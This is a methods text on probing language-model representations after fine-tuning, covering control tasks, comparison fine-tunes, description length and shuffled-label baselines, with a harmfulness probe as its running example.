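The question-answering results in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* show how much a drop in accuracy on the controls can inflate the excess gain. Answering questions about a passage requires some grasp of how its parts fit together, so a researcher might expect this training to help a probe detect reversed clauses. Suppose reversed clauses are the target, and swapped words and ill-fitting words are the controls. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12 at the CLS token, and the resulting excess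 gain.

| Model | Reversed clauses (target) | Swapped words (control) | Ill-fitting word (control) | Excess gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +0.56 | −1.50 | −1.89 | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa | +0.50 | −4.33 | −3.01 | 4.2 |
| ALBERT | +0.92 | −3.46 | −2.91 | 4.1 |

The target barely moved, and the study calls the effect on reversed clauses negligible, even though an excess gain of four points looks like a clear success. Switching to mean pooling does not solve the problem, because the excess gain in ALBERT is still 2.9 points although the target's score fell by 0.27.

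A positive excess gain in this situation means that the target held up better than the controls. This may be useful to a developer who wants to train a model for a new task without weakening a harmfulness probe. But preserving harmfulness while other properties become harder to read is different from improving the representation of harmfulness.

Any report of results should therefore include both the target's own gain and the excess gain, and both must be clearly above zero to support a claim of specific improvement.

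To understand the controls' decline, researchers can use mean pooling to check whether the information is still available at other tokens, and saved checkpoints to see when the decline began. An early drop, like the one during training on semantic roles, suggests that the new task quickly displaced other information, whereas a decline that starts late and continues is more consistent with slow drift.

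### What a comparison fine-tune adds

A comparison fine-tune can show what would have happened to the target under some other training, which control properties cannot. Researchers train a second copy of the base model for as long, and on as much data, as the first, but they choose data that should not affect the target. To study training on harmful requests, for example, they might train the second copy on requests about cooking.

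Let S_comp(T) be the probe's score for the target on this second copy. The difference between the two models' gains is

G_fine(T) − G_comp(T) = S_fine(T) − S_comp(T),

because both gains start from the same base score. The property, the texts and the probing method are all identical, and only the training differs.

Unlike the excess gain, this difference does not depend on a general improvement helping the target and the controls equally. If any chat training would raise the harmfulness score more than the tense score, using control properties would make this look like a specific gain, but the comparison model's harmfulness score would also rise more than its tense score.

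Suppose that harmfulness gains 0.08 after training on harmful requests and the controls gain 0.01 on average, so that the excess gain is 0.07. In the model trained on cooking requests, harmfulness gains 0.05 and the controls again gain 0.01, for an excess gain of 0.04. Only the remaining 0.03 can be credited to the harmful requests. (All these figures are invented.)

Subtracting one run's excess gain from the other's also corrects for one run having a stronger general effect. The controls would reflect that extra effect too, so the subtraction would remove it as long as it was equal for the target and the controls.

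The comparison model can also mislead. If training on harmful requests improved how the model processes such requests in general, and training on cooking requests did not, a researcher comparing the two models would wrongly attribute the whole difference to harmfulness. Controls measured on the same harmful requests would reveal the mistake. The concern is realistic because Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's representations less for texts unlike the fine-tuning data.

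Their three fine-tuned models also show that the result can depend on which model is used for comparison. For phrase types, the model trained on parsing scored 4.3 points higher than the one trained on question answering and 6.5 points higher than the one trained on entailment. The second gap is larger because entailment training lowered the score by about two points. The three runs used different datasets of different sizes, so the comparisons are only rough. But even well-matched runs could disagree in this way, so using two comparison models trained on different unrelated data is safer than using one.

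Both kinds of training should use the same number of examples, learning rate, number of steps, batch size and weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero during training). Luo and colleagues found that the learning rate and weight decay both altered how soon representations drifted. The comparison data should have the same chat format and similar lengths, and should be about as narrow as the original data, since narrow training leaves shifts that broad training does not. Each kind of training also needs several random seeds. If scores vary by 0.7 points between runs, as they did for BERT, a one-point difference between two single runs could easily be chance.

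Instead of using unrelated data, researchers can keep the original texts and randomly reassign their labels. Both models then see the same texts, so any remaining difference between them must come from the relation between texts and labels, whereas with unrelated data it could also come from exposure to the texts themselves. Laubrock's study of authorship judgements used both approaches.

But training on wrong labels does affect a model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 on clean data and on copies with deliberate errors. When 40% of the sentiment labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 75.5% in GPT-2, from 94.4% to 57.7% in Qwen2 and from 94.1% to 85.1% in Llama-2. Spelling errors in the input changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in all three. The distortion from noisy training was greatest in the layers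 that carried the most information about the task.

Shuffling the labels of a balanced yes-or-no task makes about half of them wrong, which is more than at the highest level in that study. The shuffled-label model may therefore lose some of the base model's ability to represent the target, which would make the properly trained model look better even if it had gained nothing. Comparing both models with the base model can reveal this. If the target scores 0.78 in the base model, 0.79 after proper training and 0.70 after training on shuffled labels, then 0.08 of the 0.09 difference between the two trained models comes from damage to the shuffled-label model.

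A comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated data with correct labels is usually the better default. Adding a shuffled-label model is useful when exposure to the texts could seriously explain the gain. For many published models, researchers can't train either comparison because the developer has not released the training data or the settings. They can then use other public models fine-tuned from the same base as rough comparisons. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has a chat version from its developer and a version that another company trained on reasoning examples. If the score for the target property rises by the same amount in both, the gain is probably not due to anything that only one of them learned.

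## Testing the probe itself with random labels for word types

Control properties and comparison fine-tunes show what the extra training did to a model, but not how much of a probe's score comes from memorising words, since a probe could be memorising in every run. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this memorisation with an artificial task that a probe can solve only by memorising.

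### How the control task works

The method starts from a real task that labels individual words, such as part-of-speech tagging (noun, verb and so on). It also relies on the difference between a word type and its occurrences: "the cat saw the dog" has five words but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. Researchers then take four steps:

1. Draw one random tag for each word type, using the tags of the real task in roughly their real proportions.
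2. Relabel the whole corpus, giving every word the random tag of its type regardless of context.
3. Train a new probe on these labels, with the same activations and settings as the real probe.
4. Subtract the new probe's held-out accuracy from the real probe's. The difference is the selectivity.

In an invented corpus of three sentences, a random draw assigned the tag noun to "the", "peels" and "strip", the tag verb to "dogs" and "some", and the tag determiner to "bark".

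| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs bark (training) | determiner, noun, verb | noun, verb, determiner |
| The bark peels (training) | determiner, noun, verb | noun, determiner, noun |
| Some dogs strip the bark (test) | determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun | verb, verb, noun, noun, determiner |

In the real task, "bark" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the other two, so a probe needs information about the context. In the control task, "bark" is always labelled a determiner, and grammar doesn't help predict the label. A probe that has perfectly memorised the training labels gets "dogs", "the" and "bark" right in the test sentence but has to guess "some" and "strip", which were not in the training sentences. If the three tags are equally likely, its expected accuracy is 3/5 + 2/5 × 1/3, or 73%. In general, the highest expected accuracy is the share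 of test words whose types occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

### Which probes memorise

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 part-of-speech tags. They used about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus of English. The table shows accuracy in per cent at ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
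|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large multilayer probe did nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, probably partly because a few very common words make up much of any text.

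Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to learn a separate label for every word. Penalizing large weights worked too, but only within a narrow range of settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably make multilayer probes more selective. Stopping training early made little difference for tagging.

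Selectivity can be negative. In a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the control randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. Hewitt and Liang still accept that a multilayer probe may be the better choice for this task, because a simpler probe scored only 89.0% on the real task.

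### Is memorisation a fault?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. Choosing the most selective probe also means choosing one that is bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

The two sides also disagree about errors. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their multilayer probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plurals. They suspected that a powerful probe combines clues that the model keeps separate. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that the more accurate probe makes fewer errors overall and is therefore less likely to mislead.

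These objections are strongest when selectivity is the only criterion for choosing a probe. They matter less when the control task is used only to measure memorisation, because its artificiality is then useful. If a harmfulness probe improves only because fine-tuning made the word "explosives" easier to recognise, the model has not gained the better representation of harmfulness that the developer wanted.

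Preferring simple probes has its own problems. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with a one-hot code, which identifies each word type and contains no context. With only very simple probes allowed, the one-hot code gave higher accuracy. The paper recommends plotting accuracy against the probe's complexity instead of fixing either one, and using harder tasks, since a lookup table alone gets 86% of English part-of-speech labels right. On full grammatical parsing, BERT scored 0.57 on the paper's summary of the whole accuracy-complexity curve and a set of fixed word vectors scored 0.40, a much clearer advantage for BERT than on part-of-speech labels.

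### Why a gain means easier access

A more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concerns what any probe can show. Let X be a text, T the property and h(X) the model's activations. The mutual information I(T; X) is the number of bits by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the property. Because the model computes h(X) from the text alone,

I(T; h(X)) ≤ I(T; X).

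If different texts always produce different activations, it is possible in principle to reconstruct the text from the activations. They then hold at least as much information as the text, and

I(T; h(X)) = I(T; X).

The same equation holds for the base model and the fine-tuned model, so in the running example, the fine-tuned activations contain no more information about harmfulness than the requests themselves. The gain means that a particular kind of probe, trained on a limited number of examples, can extract that information more easily.

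*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, because it gives the best estimate of the mutual information. But perfect probes would score the same before and after fine-tuning, so this advice defeats the purpose of comparing the two models. The paper acknowledges that researchers may instead care about how easy the information is to extract, but says ease of extraction still needs a rigorous definition.

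The paper's experiments show why ease of extraction matters. In theory, BERT's activations hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fixed word vectors do. But in six of the eleven languages tested, the estimate for BERT was lower, by up to 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tags, because the probes had too little data to extract all the information in the activations.

### Description length

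*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers one way to measure how easily information can be extracted from activations. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations of n texts, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the shorter her message can be.

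In the version that is easier to implement, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_m = n. For the first block she uses a plain code that costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and the probe's predictions shorten the code for the next block. They retrain after every block. The total length is

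L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to m − 1 and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code, even if a slower one eventually catches up.

The next table uses invented figures to apply this to 1,000 requests. For simplicity, each probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

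| Labels | Base model: probability | Base model: bits | Fine-tuned model: probability | Fine-tuned model: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.70 | 51 | 0.82 | 29 |
| 201–500 | 0.80 | 97 | 0.85 | 70 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.85 | 117 | 0.85 | 117 |
| Total | | 365 | | 316 |

By the last block, the two models perform equally well, so comparing their final scores would show no gain. The fine-tuned model's code is still 49 bits shorter because its probe needed fewer examples.

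Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a probe with two hidden layers. At ELMo's embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). But code length, for which lower is better, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while code length was lower for the real tags in all ten.

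A second version, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Pimentel and colleagues point out that this kind of measure depends on which weights the researchers assume to be likely beforehand, so researchers can bias the result towards a probe they favour. The online code needs no such explicit assumption, but it still depends on how the probe is trained.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, doubt that description length is necessary. They found that exact memorisation could solve 97% of the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech test items. After they removed those items, a linear probe scored 83.3% on BERT and only 24.8% on a copy with random weights, so plain accuracy was enough to separate the two. They add that, for a simple probe and a very large dataset, the standard approximation of the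 number of bits needed to describe the probe depends only on the number of weights and examples, so it is the same for both representations. That argument is less relevant to a study with 1,000 requests, where differences in learning speed are more likely to matter.

Description length also has an advantage for properties such as formality, because it does not require random labels for words. But fine-tuning that makes every property easier to read would shorten the code for all of them, so researchers who use description length should also compute the saving in bits for the control properties, with the same number of texts and equally balanced classes.

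### The control score also depends on the model

A probe's accuracy on random labels depends both on the probe and on how easily it can recognise words in a particular model's activations. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared GPT-2 with a copy whose weights were random. On the control task, a linear probe's accuracy was 48.8% with the trained model and 35.8% with the copy. For a multilayer probe, the figures were 69.6% and 45.7%.

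This dependence can make selectivity a misleading way to rank methods. Li and colleagues also tried a method without a separate probe, training a prefix that prompts GPT-2 to output the tag. Its selectivity was 19.8 points, the lowest of the three methods and less than half the linear probe's 40.8. Yet with the random model it reached only 13.1% on the real task, barely better than always choosing the most common tag. The method seems to have learned very little about tagging on its own, which is the goal of a selective method.

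Hewitt and Liang had already used the same dependence to compare layers. They included an untrained version of ELMo, which kept the trained word embeddings but processed context with random weights. The results are percentages for a linear probe.

| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First trained layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
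| Second trained layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Real accuracy is hardly better for the second trained layer than for random processing. But words are much harder to recognise in the trained layer, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must get more of its accuracy from something other than word identity. This is plausible, although the control score does not show which information the real probe used.

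An untrained model is a useful baseline because its random layers still pass on the words and mix in some context. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparing a probe with random guessing does not separate structure that the model computes from structure already in the input. It therefore compares trained BERT with 100 copies that keep the embeddings but have random weights in the layers above. Using many copies shows how much scores vary by chance.

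Like a text-only score, the untrained score is the same for both models, so subtracting it from each model's score doesn't change the gain. But comparing it with the base model's score can show whether that score reflects anything the model learned. If a formality probe scores 0.74 on the base model and 0.73 on untrained copies, the base score is no evidence that the model has learned to represent formality, though formality may still be a usable control.

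### Why sentences need a different control

Random labels work for words because words recur, but they work less well for larger units. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) gives a random label to each pair of word types, for a task about how two words are connected in a sentence. These labels are harder to memorise because there are more pairs than words.

Whole sentences rarely recur, so if each of the 1,000 requests received its own random label, a probe could memorise all the training labels and still do no better than chance on new requests. Selectivity would then be the real score minus chance, which adds no information. For this reason, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) used a control task for part-of-speech tagging but not for classifying news articles by topic, where it compared the models with an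 untrained network instead.

Some researchers assign random labels to whole items instead of word types. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D, then subtracts the probe's accuracy on these answers from its accuracy on the real ones. If no training question appears in the test data, the expected control accuracy is 25%, which is chance. In that case, the check may reveal a faulty procedure, but it cannot measure how much the probe gains from memorising.

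*Refit the Probe* (2026) found a similar result with sequences of symbols. It moved whole series of labels from one sequence to another, which preserved any pattern across positions. On a task with a 50% baseline, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. Nothing the probes learned from the moved labels carried over to new sequences. This control is closer to a shuffled-label baseline, which reassigns labels among examples, than to Hewitt and Liang's task.

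A better substitute for requests is to randomise the labels of something that does recur:

- **Topic.** Every request about cooking gets one random label and every request about medicine gets another draw.
- **Template.** All requests that begin "How do I" share a label, as do all those that begin "Write a".
- **Source.** All requests from the same dataset, website or author share a label.

The training and test data must contain different requests from the same groups, so that a probe can do well only by recognising the group. Its score then shows how well a probe could do by memorising topics, templates or sources. The 35 group-based labels in the earlier study of unsafe prompts can serve as this kind of control.

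With few groups, random labels can easily resemble the real ones. Suppose that there are g equally large topics, half of them entirely harmful and half entirely harmless, and that half of all topics receive the random label "yes". The share of requests on which the random and real labels agree averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

1 / (2√(g − 1)).

That is 0.17 for 10 topics and 0.08 for 40. Repeating the draw and averaging the scores does not solve this, because an agreement of 0.3 helps a probe as much as 0.7. Researchers should instead assign "yes" to half of the harmful topics and half of the harmless ones, which fixes the agreement at 0.5. They can then repeat this balanced draw to see how much the score varies.

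A high group score is a warning only if the groups predict the target. If half the requests on every topic are harmful, the topic does not help a probe predict harmfulness, however easy the topic is to recognise.

Researchers can also run the original word-level task on the words in the requests, using the activations at each word's position. This shows whether fine-tuning made individual words easier to recognise at those positions. It is only indirect evidence of what a last-token probe could memorise, because that probe uses activations from a different position.

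### Preventing memorisation instead of measuring it

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that a control task is unnecessary if the training and test data have no words in common. They trained linear probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. Every test word was new, so a probe could not score well by memorizing the answer for each training word.

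The argument holds for whole words, but parts of words can still recur. When a word consisted of several tokens, Datta and colleagues used the activation of the last one. If a model splits off the ending "-ness", a probe could learn that words with this last token contain at least two s's and apply this to new words. In a separate test on individual tokens, the researchers used different tokens for training and testing, which rules out this shortcut.

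Chat requests can't be split into folds that share no words, since nearly all of them contain words like "the" or "how". Researchers can still separate the words most likely to give away the answer, as SentEval does with the verbs that determine tense, or keep each topic within one fold. Similarly, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) puts all activations from one question into the same fold, because activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

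If every topic stays within one fold, a control that assigns random labels by topic would score at chance by design, so it is not worth running. With folds split by topic alone, a template that appears in every fold could still help the probe. Templates would need their own control, or each template would also have to stay within one fold.

### What a change in selectivity can mean

In terms of gains,

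change in selectivity = G(real task) − G(control task).

Very different changes in the model can therefore produce the same result.

| Real score | Control score | Selectivity | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Up | The property became easier to read, with no sign of easier memorisation |
| Up | Up by the same amount | Flat | Easier memorisation could account for the gain, but the property may also have improved |
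| Up | Up by more | Down | Memorisation became much easier, which does not rule out a real improvement |
| Flat | Down | Up | Memorisation became harder, and the property is no easier to read than before |
| Down | Down by more | Up | The property became harder to read, but memorisation suffered more |

ELMo's layers are an example of the last row. From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 on the control task, so selectivity rose by 5.4. Selectivity alone would look like evidence that tagging had improved.

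Aduah and Meyer compared the multilingual model XLM-R with versions trained further on African languages, and found higher selectivity for part-of-speech tags in the adapted versions. They take this as evidence that the further training added linguistic knowledge. That is a reasonable explanation if accuracy on the real tags rose too, but selectivity could also have risen because individual words became harder to recognise.

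The ease of memorising words can change as a model learns, so researchers need to rerun the control task on each model instead of relying on the base model's score. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, which tracked 12 properties over 19 checkpoints from the initial training of two Pythia models. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes on both the real and the random labels, with three random seeds.

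In the running example, suppose each topic gets a random label and topic partly predicts harmfulness. The AUROC for harmfulness rises from 0.78 to 0.86. If the control score rises from 0.60 to 0.61, selectivity rises from 0.18 to 0.25, and easier topic recognition probably doesn't explain most of the gain. If the control score rises from 0.60 to 0.67, selectivity barely changes, and easier topic recognition could explain nearly all of the gain. (The control scores are invented too.) Subtracting the control score is only a rough guide, because the real probe may not rely on topics as much as the control probe, which has no other information to use.

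High selectivity also does not rule out that a probe relies on surface cues. Barez and colleagues describe it as a sign that the activations encode the property, but random labels test only for the kind of memorisation that researchers design them to require. For example, random labels for individual words would not follow the benchmark layout that Devbunova's first probe detected, so that probe could have been highly selective and still have measured layout instead of the intended property.

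## Running and reading a shuffled-label baseline

A shuffled-label baseline reassigns the labels among individual examples, so its scores show how high a probing procedure can score by chance alone. If every example with the same word, topic or template got the same random label, the probe could memorise those pairings.

The method is older than language-model probes. Golland and Fischl (2003) used it for classifiers that sort medical scans into two groups, where researchers have few scans and very many measurements from each. Probing studies often have the same problem of too few examples for the number of measurements.

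### The procedure

For the harmfulness probe on one of the two models, the steps are:

1. Run the complete procedure on the real labels and record the held-out score.
2. Shuffle the 1,000 labels among the requests. Each request keeps its activations, and there are still 500 labels of each kind.
3. Repeat every step that uses labels. This includes dividing the requests into balanced folds, choosing the layer and the penalty, training the probe, and scoring it on held-out requests with their shuffled labels.
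4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Count how many of them are at least as high as the real score. Call this number b and compute

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling is one more random arrangement. The real score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1 + B scores, so the chance that it ranks first is 1 / (1 + B). The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling.

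With ten shuffles, p cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the real score beats all ten. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, 0.01 takes 99 and 0.001 takes 999. A p-value at this lower limit mainly reflects the number of shuffles. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) therefore describes a p-value of 0.0001 from 10,000 permutations as the test's "resolution floor" and not an estimate.

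Leaving out the 1s gives p = b / B, which is zero whenever the real score beats every shuffled one. According to *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010), this mistake is common in published genomics work and understates p by about 1/B. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the labels do not matter, and under that assumption the real score belongs among the shuffled ones. A statistics blog post, Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013), reports the objection that if the labels do matter, the real score comes from a different distribution and should not be included. Brainder still considers the corrected formula the most suitable one in practice.

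Some studies shuffle only the training labels and score the probe against the real held-out labels. The average score over many shuffles is still close to chance, but individual scores can be further from it because a probe trained on meaningless labels points in an arbitrary direction. If the real classes lie far apart in the activations, even an arbitrary direction may rank most harmful requests above the harmless ones, or below them. Shuffling all the labels before splitting the data avoids this.

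Shuffling the labels does not change the activations, so the language model has to process the texts only once, but each shuffle requires training new probes. With 32 layers, eight penalties, five folds and a four-way split of each training set to choose the layer and penalty, a single run trains about 5,100 probes, and 999 shuffles require about five million. If researchers fix the layer and penalty in advance, each shuffle needs only five probes.

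### What a chance result means

A shuffled-label baseline tests the hypothesis that labels and activations are independent (Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López, 2017, *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*). A low p-value is evidence against that hypothesis. The classifier has then found "a real class structure in the data" (Ojala and Garriga, 2010, *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*), but that structure may not be the property that interests the researchers. Comparing a classifier's accuracy with chance amounts to testing whether two groups have the same distribution (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016, *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*). The activations of harmful and harmless requests, for example, could differ only because the harmful ones are longer.

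Shuffled scores near chance are what any sound procedure should produce. For a fixed probe and n₁ and n₀ held-out texts in the two classes, the standard deviation of the AUROC under random labels is about

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)].

With 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the standard deviation of the shuffled scores is 0.018, so about 95% of them should lie between 0.46 and 0.54. Both real scores in the running example, 0.78 and 0.86, would almost certainly beat all 999 shuffled scores and give p = 0.001, so the test can't distinguish between the two models. Subtracting the average shuffled score doesn't help, because that average is about 0.5 for both models and the gain remains 0.08.

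A probe can also have a low p-value and still work poorly. With 10,000 balanced texts, the standard deviation of the shuffled-label AUROC is only 0.006, so an AUROC of 0.52 would be highly significant but useless for most purposes. Among 2,331 experiments with ordinary classifiers, Arias and colleagues found 182 with a p-value of at most 0.045 and an F1 score below 0.5.

A shuffled-label baseline does not rule out surface cues, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and the cue along with every other link. Devbunova's first probe for evaluation awareness, which had learned to detect benchmark layout, would presumably have scored at chance on shuffled labels and very well on the real ones. The baseline also cannot show whether fine-tuning raised probe scores in general, because the shuffled score for every property would be about 0.5 both before and after.

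The baseline also can't show whether a probe has memorised words. This is its main difference from Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word type one fixed random tag, so a probe can score well by memorising the tags. When tags are shuffled among all the words in the corpus, "bark" can have different tags in different places, so recognising the word doesn't help, and the best a probe can do is give every word the most common tag. A harmfulness probe that has only memorised a label for "explosives" could therefore do well on the real labels while its shuffled-label baseline scores no better than always guessing the most common label.

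Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) report a typical result in *Knowing Before Answering*. They studied systems that fetch documents and pass them to a language model together with a question. Linear probes on the last token predicted whether five documents contained an answer, contained no answer or contradicted each other. The 1,435 test items were divided equally among the three labels, and all versions of a question stayed on the same side of the train-test split. Across 16 models, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Random guessing on that many items would average 0.333, with a standard deviation of 0.012.

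The shuffled-label result is good evidence that the code does not leak individual labels from the training data to the test data, but it is evidence of little else. Huq and colleagues created each contradiction by adding an edited copy of the document that contained the answer, so every example labelled "conflict" had two nearly identical documents. A probe could reach an accuracy of 0.67 by detecting the repetition and guessing between the other two labels. Most of the models scored much higher, so repetition cannot fully explain their results, but the shuffled score would have been about 0.33 even if it did. A text-only baseline that used word frequencies scored 0.356, but word frequencies may not show that a passage occurs twice.

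The study also compares OLMo 2 1B before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy was 0.75 in the base model, 0.77 after training on example dialogues and 0.78 in the final chat version. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.337, 0.333 and 0.332. These shuffled scores don't indicate whether the three-point improvement was specific to judging evidence or would also have appeared in a probe for verb tense.

### When the shuffled score is not at chance

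A shuffled score can be far from 0.5 without any mistake if the classes are imbalanced. If 90% of the requests are harmless, a probe that always predicts "harmless" is 90% accurate however the labels are shuffled, so chance accuracy is 90%. The p-value is still valid because every shuffled dataset has the same imbalance.

Scores well below chance can come from the way the folds divide the classes. Suppose researchers have 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts and test on one text at a time. When they hold out a harmful text, they train on 99 harmful and 100 harmless ones. A probe that has learned nothing else will predict the more common class, "harmless", and be wrong. The reverse happens for each harmless text, so accuracy can fall towards zero. Pooling the probe's outputs from several unbalanced folds into one AUROC causes a milder version of the same problem. Folds with equal shares of each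 class prevent both problems.

Duplicates raise the shuffled score only if the copies share a label after shuffling, as when researchers shuffle the labels, copy some texts to balance the classes and only then split the data. If 20% of the test texts have a copy in the training data, and the probe memorises those and scores 50% on the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. But if the copies were already in the dataset, shuffling labels each copy independently. The shuffled score then stays at chance while the duplicates still raise the real score, so researchers need to search the data for duplicates even when the baseline is at chance.

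Related texts cause the same trouble as exact copies. In *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis show that the result of a shuffled-label baseline depends heavily on what researchers shuffle. They trained a small neural network to separate images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9, and tested whether it would detect a rotation applied to one class. When they rotated neither class, accuracy was still about 99%, because the network could learn the shapes of the digits. They then reassigned the labels by digit instead of by image, so that all the 3s, for instance, moved to the other class together. There are 252 ways to divide ten digits into two labelled groups of five. The network did about as well on these arbitrary divisions as on the real one, and p was above 0.9.

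Shuffling the same labels image by image would have lowered accuracy to about 50% and made the result look highly significant. Both tests would be correct, but the image-level shuffle tests whether labels and images are related at all, while the digit-level shuffle tests whether the real division is easier to learn than any other division of the same digits.

Researchers who probe chat requests face this choice whenever many requests come from one template or one author. Suppose the 1,000 requests came from 50 templates, 25 entirely harmful and 25 entirely harmless, and the probe gave nearly the same output to every request from a template. The AUROC would then vary by chance about as much as it would with only 50 texts, and its standard deviation would be 0.08 instead of 0.018. A score of 0.60 would be more than five standard deviations above chance if the researchers shuffled individual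 labels, but little more than one if they shuffled whole templates. Nadaf applies the same principle by counting prompts rather than individual answers, because a model's answers to one prompt are correlated.

Shuffling by group requires enough groups. In one test on real data, Wadduwage and colleagues used light-scattering measurements from five strains of bacteria, two of them resistant to an antibiotic. Their classifiers were 70% to 80% accurate, with p-values between 0.8 and 1.0, and they conclude that the measurements carry no signal of resistance. But there are only ten ways to assign the labels to five strains, so p could never have been below 0.1, and such a small test can't establish that a signal is absent.

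Keeping each group within one fold also stops the real probe from scoring higher by recognising groups. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed models for judgements about people in short stories, such as whether someone had acted on purpose. The more controlled stories came from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario, and each fold tested the probe on a type missing from its training data. The researchers also altered a model's activations along a real probe's direction and compared the effect with that of an equally large change along a shuffled-label probe's direction.

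### How picking the best layer raises the score

A shuffled-label score can also exceed chance because researchers report only the highest of many scores. For example, in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained probes on every second layer of four models to predict whether an answer was correct, using 400 questions in textbook style. For each model and style, they reported the layer that did best on the test set.

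With shuffled training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. At the best layer, however, the averages for the four styles were 0.539, 0.553, 0.578 and 0.558, and the highest single score was 0.622.

Chance can account for scores of this size. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the test set, the formula above gives a standard deviation of 0.041. The study tested 13 to 17 layers per model. The highest of 15 independent random scores would be 0.57 on average, or 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are not independent and the expected maximum is somewhat lower. The observed average was 0.557.

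The fair comparison for a best-layer score is therefore a best-layer shuffled score. Mishra and colleagues cite the all-layer average of 0.488 in their main text and give the best-layer figures in an appendix. For textbook questions this makes little difference, because the real probes averaged 0.775. For clinical notes it matters more. On questions that were absent from training in every style, the real probes averaged only 0.631, about 0.05 above the shuffled ones. (The study may have calculated the two averages on slightly different sets of questions.)

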